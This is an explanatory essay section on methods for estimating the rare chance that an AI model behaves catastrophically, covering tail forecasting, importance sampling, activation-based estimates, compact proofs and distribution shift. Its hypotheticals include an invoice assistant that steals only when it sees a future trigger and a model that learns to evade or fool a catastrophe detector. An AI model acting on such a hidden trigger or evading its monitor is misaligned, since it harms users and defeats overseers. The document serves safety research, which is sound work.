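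Even a failure rate of one in a billion may be too high. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, a one-in-a-billion failure rate means one failure per day on average. Keeping the chance of any failure in a year below 1 percent would require a rate below about three in 100 trillion, and supporting that rate would take about 110 trillion samples without a failure.

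### Forecasts from small tests

Counting failures wastes information, because a model that answers a query safely once might answer it dangerously on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the bad behavior. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

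$$-\log Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-k}$$

The constants A and k come from a line fitted to the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

Suppose the level is 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives a forecast of 10^−2.67, or about 0.2 percent, for 10,000 queries. Repeating the step gives about 1.7 percent for 100,000 queries.

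The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 new queries would be to elicit the information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test queries' scores. The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, but only on multiple-choice questions.

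These forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the experiments draw the test and deployment queries from the same source. The method also needs the dangerous behavior to leave some trace in the test scores. If the invoice assistant steals only when it sees a 2030 blockchain, its ten highest test scores come from ordinary mistakes, and a line fitted to them contains no information about the theft.

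### A detector and a model

The Alignment Research Center wants to calculate the probability from the model's structure instead. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an AI engineering assistant M, which reads a project description and suggests an action. A catastrophe detector C decides whether the action would cause large-scale harm. The Center assumes that developers can use C during training, but that running it on everything M produces afterwards would take too many resources.

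Like Christiano, the Center objects that adversarial training depends on somebody finding a catastrophic input. The Center proposes treating the testers as a random process that produces inputs. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding. A million attempts will almost certainly find nothing, so adversarial training will have nothing to train on. But the process still defines a distribution D with a definite probability of catastrophe, which an estimator could try to calculate.

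For instance, suppose C flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 particular directions at once. If a separate feature in M makes the action extreme in each direction, and each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, the estimate is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. A few thousand samples are enough to measure how often each feature is active, without observing all 20 together. The estimate relies heavily on the features being independent. If they share a cause, all 20 could be active together on as many as 1 percent of inputs.

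Developers could then train M to lower the estimate. The Center expects its methods to provide the relaxation that relaxed adversarial training needs. The estimate would cover all the failures in D, while Hubinger's maximum over pseudo-inputs covers only those that fit a single description.

### Rare words from small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned the problem into a benchmark. The task is to estimate how likely a language model is, given a random input, to rank one particular token highest as the next one. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or scrambled Python code. They measured the true probabilities by brute force, using 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples for each model and kind of input. They then chose tokens with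 probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion and gave each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs, too few for random sampling to be useful.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution q that favors the rare output and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of the input x, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

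where t is the target token and the last factor is 1 if the model outputs it and 0 otherwise. If one draw from q in 1,000 produces the token, and those inputs are a million times likelier under q than under p, the estimate is one in a billion. One version changes the odds of each input token separately. The other takes a guided random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

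The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations. The better of them, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and treats them as independent. Suppose the token appears only when a and b are both high, and each is high on one input in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs will probably contain no input where both are high, but it will contain about ten high values of a and ten of b. Pairing every a with every b gives 100 million combinations, and both are high in about 100 of them. The estimated probability is therefore one in a million, which is correct if a and b are independent.

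Both importance sampling methods beat the decomposition, which beat a simple bell-curve fit. Wu and Hilton still prefer the activation methods as a research direction because training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is adversarial training again. Activation methods don't search for inputs, so training against their estimates might reduce failures whose triggering inputs nobody can find. In Wu and Hilton's example, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

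The ranking of the methods has not held up well. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The methods often returned zero, which has an infinite score, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer with a real model would not have those probabilities.

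Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark without this adjustment, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. The decomposition gave estimates that were systematically too high, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their method breaks the rare event into stages that are each more likely. For example, if each of nine stages keeps a tenth of the activations that survived the one before, the final probability is one in a billion. This method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

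Which of the two activation methods looks better depends on how the scoring weighs underestimates against overestimates. The new method did as well or better when the two counted about equally, and the decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A safety guarantee needs the second kind of scoring, since an underestimate can let a dangerous model pass. The decomposition tends to overestimate, but it is not sound, because nothing in the method prevents an underestimate.

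The test is also far from catastrophic behavior. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that developers worried about one token could block it. A real catastrophe would probably take a long series of actions. Two years later, Parulekar and Liu still used the same three small models.

### Beating sampling on random networks

After this benchmark, the Alignment Research Center set a more specific goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output by reasoning from its structure. The estimate would be as accurate as random sampling with the same running time. People don't have to understand the explanation, and the Center hopes an algorithm can build it alongside training, using about as much compute as the training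 itself.

The two-unit network that could not be verified with interval bounds shows why such an algorithm has to track covariance. The network computes m = 0.5 + a − b, where a and b both equal relu(x), and it fails if m is below zero, which never happens. Suppose x follows a standard normal distribution. An algorithm that keeps only the mean and variance of a and b, and treats them as independent, puts the chance of failure at about 27 percent. If it also keeps their covariance, it finds that a − b has zero variance and correctly puts the chance at zero.

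Covariance is not always enough for an accurate estimate. In an example from the Center, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the next layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two results agree. They always agree, but an algorithm that models one layer at a time does not track how the earlier result was computed, so it gives them a 50 percent chance of agreeing. If agreement were the catastrophic outcome, the algorithm would estimate half the true risk.

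The Center's method for larger networks, cumulant propagation, tracks means and covariances and adds statistics that describe how three or more activations vary together. It calculates these layer by layer from the weights, without running the network on any input.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance that a random point satisfies many random linear conditions | Competes with sampling in theory and in practice (2025) |
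| Wide multilayer perceptrons (plain networks without attention) with random weights | Beats sampling (2026) |
| Two-layer perceptrons with a very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer is trained | Substantial progress, no complete solution (2025) |
| Trained transformers with one to four layers | Activation methods beat plain sampling but not importance sampling (2024) |

The strongest result is in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026). As the network's width n grows, its algorithm reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same error. It did even better on rare events, where roughly the computation of N samples was sometimes enough to estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N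 to within 30 percent. For example, the computation of ten million samples might be enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because it is not optimized for real hardware. More importantly, it relies on the weights being random. It starts from bell curves and tracks only the simplest departures from them, but training can make much more complicated departures important. Its accuracy is also an average over random networks, so it is not a bound for any particular network. The Alignment Research Center compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The Center expects the inductive step, updating the estimate after each step of training, to be much harder.

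### Proofs of average performance

Understanding a network can also produce a proof instead of an estimate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They found that each network pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies whichever number it attends to. The theorem they wanted has the form

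$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\text{accuracy of } M \text{ on } x\right]\ \ge\ b$$

where D gives every sequence the same probability. Since b is a proven lower bound, the failure rate on D is at most 1 − b.

The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter one uses the network's structure to show that it must be right on a given sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of what the researchers learned about the mechanism and replace parts of the calculation with approximations.

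| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the mechanism to group those sequences | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts of the network cheaply | 2 million | 28.3% |

Shorter proofs give looser bounds because they rely on worst-case assumptions about whatever they leave unexplained. These bounds are sound but far too loose for a catastrophe guarantee. The true error rate is 0.08 percent, but the second proof shows only that it is below 4.7 percent. There are at most 16.8 million sequences, so proving a failure rate below one in 16.8 million would establish that the network never fails, but only the exhaustive check comes close to that precision.

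Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks. The main obstacle is noise, meaning small unexplained errors in different parts of a network. These errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but a proof that can't show this has to assume that they do. In one attempt, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical-case heuristic, as the Center does, but then the result is no longer a proof.

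### When the inputs change

Even an exact probability applies only to the distribution D. If a new distribution D′ makes no input more than K times as likely as D does, the failure rate can rise at most K-fold:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D'}\left[C(M(x))=1\right]\ \le\ K\cdot\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x))=1\right]$$

A moderate shift is therefore manageable. With K = 1,000, a failure rate of one in a billion rises to at most one in a million. But suppose developers model the invoice assistant's inputs on today's documents, and a 2030 blockchain has a probability of one in a trillion under that model. The assistant could steal nearly every time it sees that blockchain and still meet a limit of one in a billion. Once the blockchain exists and appears in one input in 10,000, K is at least 100 million, and the assistant may steal on nearly one input in 10,000.

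One remedy is to widen D in advance, for example by adding noise to the training inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. The estimator then has to detect a tiny probability, and realistic failures may account for only a small part of it. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledges that a deceptive model may expect a particular input that the testers don't know about or can't produce. It argues that the estimate has to include whatever the model knows about its future inputs, which is also an unsolved problem.

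An adversary who chooses the input causes an extreme distribution shift, because all the probability moves to one input. An upper bound on the failure rate rules out such an attack only if the bound is below the probability of every input. For equally likely prompts of 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound must be below about 10^−4,699. With a larger bound, a failing prompt may exist, and an attacker who finds it can reuse it. The bound is more useful against attackers who search the way the testers did. If each attempt succeeds with probability below p, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is below Np, but this no longer holds once attackers adapt their method after failed attempts.

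Randomized smoothing avoids much of this difficulty because the defender adds the noise. The distribution in the proof is the one the defender samples from in use, and an attacker can only move its center. If an event has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, moving the picture by a distance d can raise that probability to at most

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

For p of one in a billion and d = 2σ, the limit is about 3 in 100,000. Smoothing also needs far fewer samples, because it only has to measure how often the most common label occurs. A deployed language model's inputs come from users, events in the world and the model's own earlier actions. The defender does not control this distribution, and no similar formula limits how far it can shift.

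### Catastrophes the detector misses

Everything so far assumes that C recognizes a catastrophe. The Center's default plan is to build C from a weaker AI system that developers trust. This system would have more time than M, could question M about its suggestions and run its own experiments, and would flag whatever it didn't understand.

An imperfect detector can still bound the rate of catastrophes. If C catches at least a fraction r of the catastrophes M would cause on D, the true rate is at most 1/r times the rate at which C fires. With r = 1 percent, a measured rate of one in a billion means a true rate of at most one in 10 million. But training M against a detector, like training it against an overseer's verdict, may only teach M to evade it, so r can fall along with the measured rate.

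If M can identify a kind of catastrophe that C can never recognize, M can cause one while the probability that C fires is exactly zero, so even a perfect estimator would estimate the risk as zero. The Center hopes to make detectors more robust by examining M's internals to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that M selected because they look harmless. The Center gave this work lower priority because it thought the estimator was more likely to fail.
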